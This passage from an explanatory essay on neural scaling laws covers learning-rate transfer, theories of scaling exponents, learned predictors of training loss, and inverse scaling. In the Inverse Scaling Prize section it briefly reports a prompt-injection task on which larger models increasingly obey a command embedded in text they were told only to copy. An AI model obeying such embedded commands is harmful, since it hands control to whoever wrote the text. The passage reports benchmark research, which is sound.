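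To find out why, they split the fall in loss into parts. Multiplying the gradient by the change in the weights gives the approximate change in loss at each step. The approximation is accurate if the weights are first averaged over recent steps, which removes their oscillations. For each weight matrix, they divided the change in loss among directions and ranked the directions by contribution. The top 60 accounted for most of the fall in loss, and their contribution was nearly the same at every width. The remaining directions contributed more in wider models, but the amount varied little with the learning rate near its best value. On this account, the best learning rate is stable because it depends mostly on the part of learning that doesn't change with width.

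Ghosh and colleagues present this explanation as a conjecture, and their evidence is qualitative. In their main comparison across learning rates, they used an algorithm to choose how many directions to count. It was restricted to choices that gave nearly the same best learning rate as the full loss, so some of the agreement came from the method itself.

With Muon on the same data, only about the top ten directions behaved alike across widths, and the learning rate transferred less well, which fits the conjecture. In an image classifier, the best learning rate was stable for the easiest quarter of the images but drifted for the hardest 5 percent. Transferred settings are therefore less reliable for an engineer who cares mostly about hard cases.

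Their most worrying example is a two-layer network trained with μP to compute a function of 15 of its 64 inputs. As the width increased, the best learning rate seemed to settle near 0.1, but at width 8,192 it jumped. The curve of loss against learning rate had two valleys, and the other one had become the lower. An engineer who had tuned only narrower networks would have had good reason to think the best rate had converged.

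The researchers suspect that the two layers needed different learning rates, although one rate had seemed enough. Dividing the second layer's rate by 50 left roughly one valley, made transfer more stable and lowered the loss.

### Does the data impose the power law?

Most of these reasons concern the settings and don't explain why the loss of a well-tuned model falls as a power of its size and data. Lavie and colleagues call the origin of scaling laws an active area of research and say the leading hypothesis is that the laws reflect the statistical structure of the data.

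Utkarsh Sharma and Jared Kaplan based their explanation on the dimension of the data. Suppose the examples lie on a d-dimensional surface inside a space with many more dimensions. A network with N parameters can divide the surface into roughly N cells, each about N^(−1/d) across. If it fits a linear function in each cell, the error is proportional to the square of the cell's width. The squared error is then proportional to the fourth power of the width, or N^(−4/d). The exponent would be 1 for four dimensions and 0.1 for forty. According to Michaud and colleagues, Yasaman Bahri and colleagues later extended the argument to the amount of data and related the exponents to a power law in the spectrum of certain kernels, which are functions that measure how similar two examples are.

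Barkeshli and colleagues object that text consists of discrete tokens and has no obvious surface of this kind. Many of the kernel results assume that a network's internal features stay fixed, but language models learn their features during training.

Liu and colleagues' *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) relies more on geometry. A network is in superposition when it represents more features than its width m can keep separate, so the features overlap. Two random directions in m dimensions have an average squared overlap of 1/m. If the overlaps cause most of the error, loss falls as 1/m, largely regardless of how common each feature is. When superposition is weak, the loss comes mainly from features the network hasn't learned, and it follows a power law only if their frequencies do, much as in the quantization model.

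*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, reports a fitted exponent for width of 0.91 ± 0.04 in open language models. This is close to the predicted 1, but differs from it by more than twice the stated error. If depth grows in proportion to width m, the parameter count N grows as m³, so 1/m becomes N^(−1/3). The Chinchilla fits gave a similar exponent, about 0.35, but people had known that number for years. The review also notes that the match doesn't identify the mechanism, and suggests testing whether the overlaps predict how loss changes when the width or the features change.

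Barkeshli and colleagues tested whether the data has to contain a power law for the loss to follow one. They built a graph of about 8,000 points with about 50,000 random links, and generated sequences by moving from each point to a randomly chosen neighbor. Neither the graph nor the sequences contain a power law. Two-layer transformers learned to predict the next point, and their loss still fell as a power law plus a constant, with an average exponent of 1.03 for model size and 0.75 for data. These fits had a mean squared error about 7 times lower than exponential fits for model size, and 24 times lower for data. But they compared no other alternative, so another curve might have fitted just as well.

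This result rules out the claim that a power law in the loss always comes from a power law in the data. It also shows that the exponent depends on the learner. Counting how often each point follows each other point would give an exponent of 1 for data, so the transformers improved more slowly with data than this method would.

The data does affect the exponents, though. In the same study, the exponent for model size was 0.98 on artificial text in which each token depended only on the one before. It was 0.55 on text generated by a one-layer transformer and about 0.5 on text from a two-layer transformer. Real web text, with the same recipe, also gave about 0.5. The exponent for data changed much less. All these values were measured, and no theory predicted them.

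### An exponent calculated from text

*Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to such a theory. According to the paper, no earlier theory could quantitatively predict a scaling exponent for a modern language model trained on natural text. Their theory covers the effect of data when the model is large enough that its size doesn't limit performance.

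It starts from how far back a model can usefully look. Tokens that are n places apart are correlated, and the correlation weakens as n^(−β). With D training tokens, random noise in the estimated correlations is about D^(−1/2), so a model can detect them only up to a distance proportional to D^(1/(2β)). Looking further back makes the next token easier to predict, and the remaining avoidable uncertainty falls as n^(−γ). Putting the two together, the loss above its floor falls as

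D^(−γ/(2β)).

For TinyStories, a collection of simple artificial stories, they measured β = 0.88 and γ = 0.325. Doubling the useful context therefore takes 2^1.76, or 3.4, times as much text and lowers the avoidable uncertainty by 20 percent. The predicted exponent is 0.325/1.76 = 0.185 for TinyStories and 0.141 for a set of Wikipedia articles. Both predictions agreed, within fairly wide margins of error, with the loss curves of transformers they trained on different amounts of the text.

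They didn't adjust the theory to fit these curves, so the agreement is much stronger evidence than a match with a known exponent. But the prediction relied partly on trained models. Correlations can be counted directly in text, but there is far too little text to count every long passage, so they got γ from the models' losses. They also published the theory together with the measurements, so it wasn't an advance forecast.

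| Source | What would set the exponent | Was the exponent known before the measurement? |
|---|---|---|
| Sharma and Kaplan | The dimension of the data | Not for modern language models |
| Bahri and colleagues | The dimension of the data or a kernel's spectrum | Not for modern language models |
| Michaud and colleagues | How common each skill is | No, they inferred it from the loss |
| Liu and colleagues | Overlap between features | Derived as 1 for width, then compared with existing models |
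| Barkeshli and colleagues | No theory offered | No |
| Cagnetta and colleagues | Correlations and uncertainty in the text | Calculated without fitting the loss curves, but published with them |

### A theory after the fact?

The best-established reasons are the least specific to neural networks. An average over many small steps is smoother than the steps themselves, a smooth function is nearly flat around its minimum, and engineers adjust most settings by rule. Together, these three facts explain much of how engineers avoided searching ten million combinations. Fast transfer is well supported for Adam in small models, but its cause is still a conjecture. The origin of the power law is also an open question, and Lavie and colleagues warn that even the form of scaling laws may be an artifact of overly constrained fits.

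These explanations don't yet form a theory of the maps. They cover different parts, and some of them compete. The quantization model requires a power law in the data, but strong superposition doesn't, and the random graphs produced a power law without one in the data. No theory derives the whole Chinchilla law, including its constants.

Cagnetta and colleagues may have the beginnings of a theory for the data term. Unlike a fitted curve, their theory comes with conditions. It should fail when the training passages are shorter than the context the model could use, or when the network is slow to learn the patterns within that context, as shallow networks are. Their tests reached a useful context of only a few tens of tokens, so it remains open whether the theory holds for models trained on trillions of tokens with passages of 100,000 tokens or more.

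## Empirical maps over many design choices

The Chinchilla law predicts loss from two variables, and the formulas for learning rate and batch size cover only a few more choices. A learned map instead takes the whole configuration of a run as input, including the optimizer, schedule and weight decay. It is a general-purpose predictor that researchers train on records of past runs, without choosing an equation in advance. If such a map were accurate, an engineer could use it to choose many settings at once.

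### Predicting loss from the whole configuration

In *Configuration-to-Performance Scaling Law with Neural Ansatz* (February 2026), Zhang, Wen and Ma introduced a learned map called NCPL. They fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B, a small open language model, on the configurations and losses of 3,225 training runs. Each configuration is a list of fields such as "optimizer: adamw". NCPL predicts the difference between a run's loss and the loss that a Chinchilla law gives for its model size and data. For one run with 268 million parameters and 25 billion tokens, the actual loss was 0.0235 nats above the Chinchilla value.

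The records came from two public projects, Marin and Step Law. Marin's runs use many different optimizers, while the Step Law runs all use AdamW and vary only the learning rate and batch size at each scale. Zhang and colleagues held out all models with more than 430 million parameters to test extrapolation. They also held out a fifth of the smaller runs to test predictions inside the range.

Li and Liu gave the same task to TabPFN, the predictor they used to forecast the Hero Run. TabPFN comes trained on artificial tables and can predict new runs from a table of past ones without further training. It predicted 1,905 losses in 1.79 seconds, while fine-tuning NCPL takes an estimated 7 to 24 GPU-hours.

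These are the average errors in nats. The fitted law is Li and Liu's version of the Chinchilla law, with a term for the learning rate where that helped:

| Records | Test runs | Fitted law | NCPL | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marin | Sizes inside the range | 0.0285 | 0.0109 | 0.0080 |
| Marin | Larger models | 0.0205 | 0.0168 | 0.0178 |
| Step Law | Sizes inside the range | 0.0234 | 0.0097 | 0.0063 |
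| Step Law | Larger models | 0.0257 | 0.0223 | 0.0227 |

Inside the range, the learned maps had errors 59 to 73 percent lower than the law's. On larger models, their errors were only 12 to 18 percent lower. Zhang and colleagues report bigger gains over their own Chinchilla law, but they fitted that law only to the best run at each scale, so it was bound to mispredict the badly tuned runs in the test.

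Even the small advantage on larger models depends on a chosen equation, the Chinchilla law. The law does most of the extrapolating, and the learned map corrects its predictions for the settings. When Zhang and colleagues trained NCPL to predict the loss directly, without the law as a baseline, its error on larger Marin models rose from 0.017 to 0.150 nats, six times the error of their Chinchilla law alone. Within the training range, the error rose only from 0.011 to 0.013. TabPFN also extrapolated worse without the baseline, and its average error on the seven large Delphi runs rose from 0.009 to 0.053 nats.

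TabPFN's error of 0.009 nats is half the average error of the Marin team's own forecast for those runs. But Li and Liu made their predictions after the runs had finished, and TabPFN's error on the largest run was 0.032 nats, over five times the Marin team's error on that run.

Li and Liu got better results on larger models by adding another formula. They fitted reference values for the learning rate and batch size as functions of model size and data, imposing a power law in model size, and gave TabPFN each run's distance from those values as an input. The error on larger Step Law models fell from 0.0227 to 0.0161 nats. NCPL had no such formula, and its recommended learning rates tended to be too high for the largest models, perhaps because the small models in its training data do best with higher rates.

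It is also hard to predict where a learned map will fail. TabPFN's errors tended to be larger for runs unlike those in its records, but the rank correlation was only about 0.4. NCPL's errors grew by a factor of 1.8 to 4 when Li and Liu changed only the order of the fields in each configuration.

### Seven settings at once

Delphi's hyperparameter sweep is a better test of many variables. Its 3,737 runs cover 24 combinations of width, batch size and training tokens. They vary seven optimizer settings, including two learning rates and two averaging constants. A full grid with five values of each setting would take 78,125 runs per combination, but the sweep has about 156.

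For each of the 24 combinations, Li and Liu hid all the losses, gave TabPFN the runs from the other 23, and ranked the hidden runs by predicted loss. The rank correlation between predicted and measured loss averaged 0.967, compared with 0.875 for XGBoost, a standard method that combines many decision trees. On average, the run TabPFN ranked first had a loss 0.0038 nats above the best measured one, compared with 0.0254 nats for XGBoost. So a learned map can handle seven settings at once, at least when the records contain similar runs. The test can't show whether untried settings would do better.

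Fitted laws were still more accurate in some comparisons with few variables. For mixtures of text from five sources, TabPFN's error was 20 to 40 percent lower than that of the best fitted law. With three sources the two were close, and with two sources the best law's error was less than half of TabPFN's. The laws also had lower error at three of four model sizes on mixtures from the RedPajama collection, so the number of sources can't fully explain which method is more accurate.

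TabPFN could also predict the effect of a complete data recipe. DataDecide had trained models of 14 sizes on each of 25 recipes. From the smaller models, TabPFN predicted the losses of the models with 750 million and 1 billion parameters to within 0.018 nats on average. When it wasn't given the recipe names, the error was 0.112 nats. However, the records included smaller models trained on every recipe in the test, so TabPFN could learn from them how good each recipe was. It would have no such runs to learn from for a new recipe.

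### Separate settings for 13 types of module

Engineers usually tune one learning rate for the whole network and adjust it by rule for different layers. Mlodozeniec and colleagues tested whether each part of a transformer would do better with its own tuned settings. They searched over the learning rate, weight decay, initial weights and AdamW's constants for each of 13 types of module, such as the embedding and the attention weights. With some multipliers that vary by depth, this came to 79 hyperparameters.

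They ran the search on a model with 50 million parameters. With the best shared settings, that model needed 2.3 times as much training to reach the same loss as with separate settings. They then used their Complete(d)P rules to transfer both sets of settings to a larger model. At about 600 times the compute, the speed-up from separate settings fell to 1.32-fold. The exact scale is uncertain because the paper elsewhere gives 420 times the compute and a 27 percent speed-up, and lists a model and dataset that imply about 13,000 times the compute. They don't know whether the gain shrank because the settings transferred imperfectly or because separate settings matter less in larger models.

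Random search, which draws every setting independently from a fixed range, failed on this problem. Too high a learning rate in one module can make the whole run diverge, and the highest safe rate differs between modules, sometimes by orders of magnitude. With wide ranges nearly every run diverges, and narrow ranges may exclude the best settings. If each of the 79 settings independently had a 95 percent chance of being safe, only 0.95⁷⁹, or 1.7 percent, of the runs would avoid diverging. In practice the safe limits also depend on one another. Standard Bayesian optimization, which fits a smooth surface to the results and uses it to choose the next trial, often failed too, because the loss changes abruptly where training becomes unstable.

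Local search worked because it stayed close to settings already known to train well. Each trial multiplied every setting of the best configuration so far by a random factor between ½ and 2. If the result was better, the search continued from there, and after 100 trials without an improvement, it narrowed the range of factors. This kind of search can get stuck in a local minimum that isn't the global one, but the team's plots of the loss showed almost none of these.

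The team also shrank the search by assuming that each setting is the product of one factor for the module type and one for the depth. Ten types in 24 layers then require 34 factors instead of 240 separate values. When the team dropped this assumption for the learning rates and continued the search, the loss hardly improved.

The full search took 5,000 runs. For the shared settings, the team had used 2,048 random trials on a coarse grid, so part of the 2.3-fold gain may be due to the more thorough search. The search produced one good configuration rather than a map, so an engineer with a new architecture would have to search again. The search method may carry over more easily. *An Open-Source Training Dataset for Foundation Models for Hyperparameter Optimization* (2026) describes a model trained to imitate search algorithms. The model did about as well as those algorithms on kinds of problems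 absent from its training.

### Language models as forecasters

Large language models have read many papers and much code about training, so they might be able to predict a training run without fine-tuning. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, November 2026) tested 11 of them on 682 real runs. Each model received the first 20 percent of a run's curve, the configuration, a description and some of the code, and had to predict the rest of the curve. Each forecast received a skill score, where 0 means it was no better than repeating the last observed value and 1 means it was perfect.

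On loss curves, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.66, barely ahead of the 0.62 for LC-PFN, a network that extrapolates using only the curve. On the much noisier reward curves from reinforcement learning, Claude Opus 5 scored 0.43 and the best curve fitter scored 0.13. No method reliably identified failing runs in advance.

Zhao and colleagues also retrained NCPL on their own records. It scored 0.79 when those records included other runs from the test run's sweep, and 0.28 when they didn't. Much of its apparent skill therefore came from interpolating between closely related experiments. Similar runs also help language models. Adding the three most similar runs from other sweeps to GPT-5.6 Sol's prompt cut its error by 39 percent when those runs came from a database of 1,726, but by only about 10 percent when the database had 17.

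In another experiment, the team trained 72 models and froze the embeddings in half of them after the part of the training curve that the forecasters saw. Given a description of the change, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 picked the better run in all 36 pairs. But every pair tested the same change, and most engineers would expect freezing part of a network to hurt it. GPT-5.6 Sol's estimate of the size of the effect is more impressive. It predicted that freezing would raise the loss by 0.098 nats, and the measured increase was 0.116.

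*ArchitectureIQ* (Ren, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested prediction without the curve. It showed language models an artificial dataset and three training recipes, and asked which recipe would do best. Guessing would be right 33 percent of the time. When all three recipes had the same architecture, leading models were right 85 to 87 percent of the time. When only the architecture differed, most of them were right 58 to 61 percent of the time, and GPT-6 Astra only 38 percent. The models' choices also depended little on the data. When the same recipes had a different winner on another dataset, accuracy was 46 to 50 percent.

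### Choices without a numerical scale

Architectures, datasets and optimizers are also harder to place on a map than learning rates. A learning rate of 0.0015 lies between 0.001 and 0.002, and its loss will usually be close to theirs. No optimizer lies halfway between AdamW and Muon in this sense. Averaging their updates and switching from one to the other in the middle of a run would produce two different new optimizers. Researchers have to decide which designs count as close to one another before they can interpolate between them.

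The simplest approach is to treat each design as a label. With this approach, NCPL learned that the Lion optimizer benefits from heavy weight decay that makes AdamW worse, and the prediction held for models larger than those in its training data. But it learned this from runs that used Lion, and it could not make such a prediction from a label that never appeared in its training data.

Another approach is to describe designs with numbers. For mixture-of-experts models, Li and Liu added the number of experts and the number active for each token to TabPFN's inputs. TabPFN's error on larger models was then 0.019 nats, compared with 0.035 for a fitted law that accounts for sparsity. This approach works for variations on a design whose parts people already know how to count.

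Researchers can also compare designs by their code. *Regression Language Models for Code* (2025) describes a language model that takes a network's computation graph as text and predicts the network's performance about as well as specialized methods do. *Towards Code-Oriented LM Embeddings for Surrogate-Assisted Neural Architecture Search* (2026) reports better predictions from ordinary PyTorch code than from a text version of the graph. Every new design has code, so it can be placed on this kind of map. However, the size of a change in code doesn't always match the size of its effect. Deleting the one line that adds a block's input to its output can make a deep network very hard to train, while rewriting the whole program in another style may not affect the network at all.

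Theory can sometimes supply a common scale, such as the effective learning rate, which can put the learning rates of different optimizers on one axis. But two optimizers with the same effective learning rate can still reach different losses, and researchers have to measure that difference.

### Will records fill the space?

The optimistic view is that most new designs recombine familiar parts, and enough records would give every new design close neighbors. The number of records is growing. Li and Liu assembled 11,091 runs from six collections, and the larger database in the experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol helped because it contained closer matches. Wang and colleagues ask contributors to their ArchSpace platform to include failed trials, which are necessary for learning a map but often missing from published papers.

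Their own two baseline designs also support this view. The best learning rate fell as the model's compute per token increased, with an exponent of 0.41 for Qwen3.5 and 0.39 for OLMo3. It also fell as the amount of data increased, with an exponent of 0.15 for both. An engineer who had measured the exponents for only one design could have guessed them for the other.

The pessimistic view is that records are densest around the designs people already use, while the most valuable new designs depart from them. Even if Durand had tested every possible propeller, his charts would not have covered jet engines. Qwen3.5 and OLMo3 are fairly similar, since both use full attention in only every fourth layer, and Wang and colleagues trained them with the same data, optimizer and schedule. Across projects that tuned the batch size along with the learning rate, the exponent for data ranges from −0.15 to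 +0.31.

ArchSpace contributors train each new architecture at five compute budgets and fit a new scaling law, rather than predicting its loss from existing records. The guidelines suggest reusing the baseline's learning rate and batch size only if the designs are similar. Zhang and colleagues doubt that NCPL can extrapolate to a new architecture or dataset, although they expect it to adapt after training on some runs of the new kind.

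The pessimistic view fits the current evidence better. NCPL lost most of its predictive skill when a single sweep was missing from its records, and a new sweep is usually a much smaller change than a new architecture. But even a design unlike any in the records might need only a few runs before a learned map could predict it accurately. Researchers could test this with the Marin runs by removing every run that used one optimizer, predicting those runs, and then putting them back a few at a time until the predictions became accurate. Zhang and colleagues split the runs by combinations of optimizer, model size and data, so the optimizer in a test run had usually appeared in the training set at another scale. If five or ten runs of a new design were enough, engineers could use learned maps for new designs without waiting for records that cover the whole design space.

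## Inverse scaling: tasks on which larger models do worse

Most of the maps described so far predict loss. Engineers care about loss mainly because models with a lower loss usually do better at useful tasks. But some tasks show inverse scaling, meaning that performance declines as models or their training compute grow, even though the loss keeps improving.

### Declines, plateaus, U-shapes and noise

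Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, tested four sizes of PaLM, a family of Google language models. Their results include an example of each shape that a curve of task scores can take. These are the percentages of correct answers:

| Shape | Task | 1 billion parameters | 8 billion | 62 billion | 540 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Repetitive Algebra | 22.0 | 39.9 | 44.6 | 90.6 |
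| Plateau | Redefine, with a worked example in the prompt | 64.8 | 68.2 | 67.1 | 69.1 |
| Inverse | Redefine | 71.5 | 64.7 | 56.7 | 44.1 |
| U-shaped | Hindsight Neglect | 46.7 | 20.0 | 44.8 | 88.3 |

On a plateau, increasing model size neither improves nor worsens performance. If performance follows a U-shaped curve, testing only the smaller models shows just the decline, which looks like inverse scaling. The term "inverse" can therefore describe only the sizes tested so far.

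A gap between two models can also be noise. On a set of 300 questions containing the word "not", PaLM scored 43.7 percent with 1 billion parameters and 46.3 percent with 8 billion. The difference is eight questions, and each score has a standard error of about 3 points. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) sensibly calls a trend inverse only if accuracy falls by more than 2 points and the confidence intervals don't overlap.

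### How a score can fall while loss improves

One task, Memo Trap, asks for a quotation that ends in the word "heavy" and then begins "Absence makes the heart grow". The model is right if it gives "heavy" a higher probability than "fonder", the usual ending. Suppose that in ordinary text 99 of every 100 occurrences of the phrase end in "fonder", and that one follows an instruction like this and ends in "heavy". Two imaginary models might assign these probabilities:

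| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| "fonder" in ordinary text | 10% | 90% |
| "fonder" after the instruction | 2% | 60% |
| "heavy" after the instruction | 4% | 10% |
| Average loss on the last word, in nats | 2.31 | 0.13 |
| Answer on the task | "heavy" (right) | "fonder" (wrong) |

The large model has learned the saying, which greatly lowers its loss. Its loss is lower even after the instruction, because it gives "heavy" a probability of 10 percent instead of 4. But the wrong ending gained much more probability than the right one, and the task score depends only on which of the two is more probable. Such instructions are rare, so even if the large model gave "heavy" 1 percent, its average loss would still be only 0.15 nats.

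### The Inverse Scaling Prize

*Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes a public contest, with a $250,000 prize pool, to find tasks on which larger models do worse. Each entry included at least 300 examples, an argument for the task's importance and a plot of results from OpenAI's GPT-3 models. The organizers also tested private models from Anthropic and DeepMind, so that a task couldn't win because of a quirk of GPT-3. Crowd workers checked a sample of the answers, because a true-or-false quiz with its labels swapped would almost certainly show inverse scaling too.

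The contest drew 99 submissions over two rounds. Eleven won third prizes of $5,000, and none won a higher prize, in part because many of the tasks didn't demonstrate serious consequences in the real world. These are the winners:

| Task | What the model should do | Tempting mistake | Proposed cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resisting Correction | Repeat a sentence exactly, typos included | Fix the typo | Strong prior |
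| Memo Trap | Give a famous saying a new ending | Give the usual ending | Strong prior |
| Redefine | Use a new meaning, such as π = 462 | Use the usual meaning | Strong prior |
| Prompt Injection | Copy or capitalize a sentence that contains a command | Obey the command | Strong prior |
| Modus Tollens | Accept the inference from "if P then Q" and "not Q" to "not P" | Reject it | Unwanted imitation |
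| Pattern Match Suppression | Break a repeating pattern | Continue it | Distractor task |
| NeQA | Answer a question containing "not" | Ignore the "not" | Distractor task |
| Sig Figs | Round to significant figures | Round to decimal places | Distractor task |
| Into the Unknown | Choose new information that helps answer a question | Choose information already given | Distractor task |
| Hindsight Neglect | Judge a bet by its odds | Judge it by its outcome | Misleading examples |
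| Repetitive Algebra | Solve an equation | Copy the previous answer | Misleading examples |

A strong prior means text memorized in training outweighs the prompt. Unwanted imitation means the model reproduces common human mistakes. A distractor task is an easier task that resembles the real one. Misleading examples are correct examples that also fit a wrong rule.

The organizers assigned these causes by examining the tasks and their results, without running experiments to isolate each cause. Wei and colleagues attribute the inverse scaling on all eleven tasks to distractors, so the four categories are best read as a way of sorting the examples.

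Some of the declines are also less meaningful than they look. Every correct answer in Modus Tollens is "yes", so a small model that always outputs "yes" scores 100 percent without any logical reasoning. On Pattern Match Suppression, PaLM's score fell only from 4.8 percent to about zero, so it was nearly flat at the bottom of the scale.

### Hindsight neglect, worked through

A Hindsight Neglect prompt contains ten solved examples and then a question. Each describes a bet and its outcome, and asks whether the person made the right decision. The right answer depends on the bet's expected value, which is each possible gain or loss multiplied by its probability and added up. Here are two of the solved examples and the final question from one prompt:

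| | Odds | Expected value | Outcome | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example | 91% chance of losing $900, 9% of winning $5 | −$818.55 | Lost $900 | No |
| Example | 30% chance of losing $5, 70% of winning $250 | +$173.50 | Won $250 | Yes |
| Question | 94% chance of losing $50, 6% of winning $5 | −$46.70 | Won $5 | No |

In all ten examples, good bets win and bad bets lose, so a model could get them all right by looking only at the outcome. In the final question, a bad bet wins, so judging by the outcome gives the wrong answer.

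Suppose a model follows the outcome rule on a fraction p of the questions, follows the expected-value rule on a fraction q, and guesses on the rest. Its accuracy is then

q + ½(1 − p − q) = ½ + ½(q − p).

The score falls whenever p grows faster than q. PaLM's score of 20.0 percent at 8 billion parameters means p exceeded q by 0.6. Reversing all of that model's answers would have given a score of 80 percent, so it was not just guessing. At 540 billion parameters, q exceeded p by about 0.77. The scores near 50 percent could come from a model that guesses or from one that follows each rule about equally often.

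### Larger models reversed many of the trends

The largest PaLM model used about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOPs, nearly five times as much as any model in the original contest. With it included, Wei and colleagues found U-shaped curves on six of the eleven tasks, inverse scaling on four and steady improvement on one.

The largest model can do poorly even when the scaling curve is U-shaped. On Memo Trap, the four PaLM models scored 54.6, 33.5, 31.0 and 40.2 percent, from smallest to largest, so the largest did worse than the smallest. McKenzie and colleagues make the same point about Resisting Correction and NeQA.

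Adding one solved example to the prompt also helped, turning the four remaining declines into U-shaped or flat curves. But when Wei and colleagues used the same handwritten example for every question, scores on Pattern Match Suppression stayed near zero. When the models wrote out their reasoning before answering, their scores on Hindsight Neglect rose to 54.9, 56.5, 90.8 and 97.1 percent, and the curve was no longer U-shaped.

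OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains the sharpest reversal. Accuracy on Hindsight Neglect fell across three GPT-3 models and GPT-3.5, then rose to 100 percent with GPT-4. But McKenzie and colleagues report that GPT-4 did worse on Memo Trap than every GPT-3 model.

Performance can also improve with scale and then get worse. On Prompt Injection, the smallest models couldn't copy the sentence. Models trained with about 10²¹ FLOPs could, but larger models increasingly followed the command inside it.

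### Longer reasoning can also lower accuracy

Since 2024, developers have also scaled the number of tokens a model writes while reasoning. Gema and colleagues looked for tasks on which longer reasoning makes the same model less accurate. In one task, the prompt mentions an apple and an orange, adds irrelevant probabilities, and asks how many fruits there are.

They varied the length of the reasoning in two ways. In one set of runs, they asked for more or less reasoning. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right with little or no reasoning, and its accuracy fell to between 85 and 90 percent with more. In the other set, they let the model choose the length, sampled five answers to each question and ranked them by length. When the prompt had five distractions, DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70 percent for its shortest answers to 30 percent for its longest. The first design gives better evidence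 that length causes errors, because in the second a model may write more as a result of having already gone wrong.

The effect also differed between models. OpenAI's o3 stayed accurate despite the irrelevant probabilities, and asking it to reason for longer made it more accurate when the distractions were snippets of Python code.

Another task was to predict students' grades from their habits. When Claude Opus 4 reasoned for longer, it relied less on hours of study, the best predictor, and more on sleep and stress. Solved examples in the prompt largely prevented this.

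Performance on the contest's own tasks declined little with longer reasoning, so inverse scaling with model size and inverse scaling with reasoning length probably have different causes. Training can also affect whether longer reasoning helps or hurts. *Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs* (2025) describes an audio model whose accuracy collapsed when it reasoned for longer. After training that rewarded the reasoning process and penalized inefficient reasoning, accuracy peaked at 77.1 percent with about 35 to 40 tokens of reasoning.

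### Ordinary benchmarks

The prize tasks were built to trip models up. Two studies from 2026 looked for inverse scaling in standard tests instead.

*Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (Hakim, April 2026) compared 31 models on 1,485 problems from five benchmarks. On 115 of the problems (7.7 percent), models with up to 10 billion parameters did better on average than those with 70 billion or more. Hakim then gave these 115 problems to three small and four large models, with and without a limit on answer length, such as 50 words for mathematics.

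Without the limit, the small models scored 84.4 percent and the large ones 40.2 percent. The limit raised the large models' score by 26.3 points and lowered the small models' by 3.1, which cut the gap by two-thirds. The ranking reversed on two of the five benchmarks, one covering grade-school mathematics and the other science and mathematics. The gap grew slightly on a reading test.

The reversals are weak evidence, because those two benchmarks contributed only 13 and 11 of the selected problems. Hakim had also chosen problems on which large models did badly. If some of those failures were bad luck, the large models would have improved under almost any new prompt. The small models' scores should then have dropped for the same reason, but they dropped only a little, so luck probably isn't the whole explanation. Rerunning the problems with a reworded prompt and no length limit would show how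 much of the gain came from brevity.

Saxena, Suglia and colleagues (October 2026) tested 19 models that take both images and text, from four families, in *On the Limits of Scale*. They compared every pair of models within a family on each category of question. A comparison counted as inverse scaling if it had at least 20 questions and the smaller model got at least five more of them right than the larger one. They found inverse scaling in 375 of 10,434 comparisons, or 3.6 percent.

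The clearest case was a jigsaw test, on which a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters scored 84 percent and one with 30 billion scored 60 percent. The larger model is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only about 3 billion parameters per token. But a dense model with 32 billion parameters also scored 22 points below the 4-billion-parameter model, so sparsity can't be the only reason for the drop.

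Many of the 375 cases could be noise. A case meets the criterion if the smaller model wins 10 of the 15 questions on which the two models differ, but if the models were equally good, the smaller one would still win at least 10 of them 15 percent of the time. Only 133 cases had a p-value below 0.05, before any correction for the thousands of comparisons. When Saxena and colleagues compared just the smallest and largest models in three of the families, they found 9 cases in 666 comparisons. So they mostly found unevenness between neighboring sizes, and few declines across the whole range.

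They also repeated the 375 cases with an instruction to reason step by step. The smaller model's median lead fell from eight questions to zero, but 96 cases, about a quarter, still met the criterion. The lead shrank partly because the smaller model became less accurate in 251 of the cases. The 96 cases are more credible because they met the criterion with both prompts, although the questions were the same both times.

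### Which comparisons isolate scale?

Only comparisons within one family can separate the effect of scale from differences in data and training, and even then the separation is often incomplete:

| Source | Comparison | What else differs |
|---|---|---|
| McKenzie and colleagues | Within each of several families | Amount of training data, in some families |
| Wei and colleagues | Within PaLM | The smallest model saw 40 billion tokens, the others 780 billion |
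| OpenAI | GPT-4 against earlier models | Probably much of the recipe, and GPT-4's size is unpublished |
| Gema and colleagues | One model at different reasoning lengths | The prompt, when they asked for a given length |
| Hakim | Small and large groups that mix families | Data, architecture and fine-tuning |
| Saxena and colleagues | Within each of four families | Sometimes the image encoder, data or fine-tuning |

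Hakim reports that larger Llama and Qwen models did worse than smaller ones on the 115 problems. But the problems were selected for that pattern, so these figures aren't independent evidence of it.

Following a single model through training gives the cleanest evidence, because only the amount of training changes. McKenzie and colleagues did this with Anthropic's models. On Hindsight Neglect, accuracy fell during training at every model size. On Resisting Correction, the largest model's trend reversed more than once during training.

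### Did the maps fail?

Designers paid for larger models because they took a lower loss as a sign of a more useful model. On tasks with inverse scaling, that sign was misleading, so a scaling law fails on them if it is treated as a map from design choices to usefulness.

The Chinchilla law predicts average loss, not task scores, so a model can answer Memo Trap questions wrongly even when the forecast of its loss is perfect. OpenAI forecast GPT-4's loss accurately, but the scores of its smaller models on Hindsight Neglect had fallen with size, and GPT-4 reversed that trend.

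This reply supports the formula but not the way designers used it. Designers also relied on a second map, from loss to usefulness, which was just as theory-free and much less tested. That map is usually a good guide. Contestants had to search for exceptions, and in Saxena and colleagues' study the larger model was ahead in about three-quarters of the comparisons. But without an explanation of why lower loss helps, designers couldn't specify the conditions under which it wouldn't.

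Fitting a curve to the task score itself also fails when the trend reverses. On Hindsight Neglect, a straight line through PaLM's scores at 1 and 8 billion parameters, plotted against the logarithm of size, reaches zero at about 38 billion. The actual score at 62 billion was 44.8 percent and rising with size. Testing more small models would not have helped if none of them had begun to use the expected-value rule, because their scores would not have shown at what size larger models would start using it.

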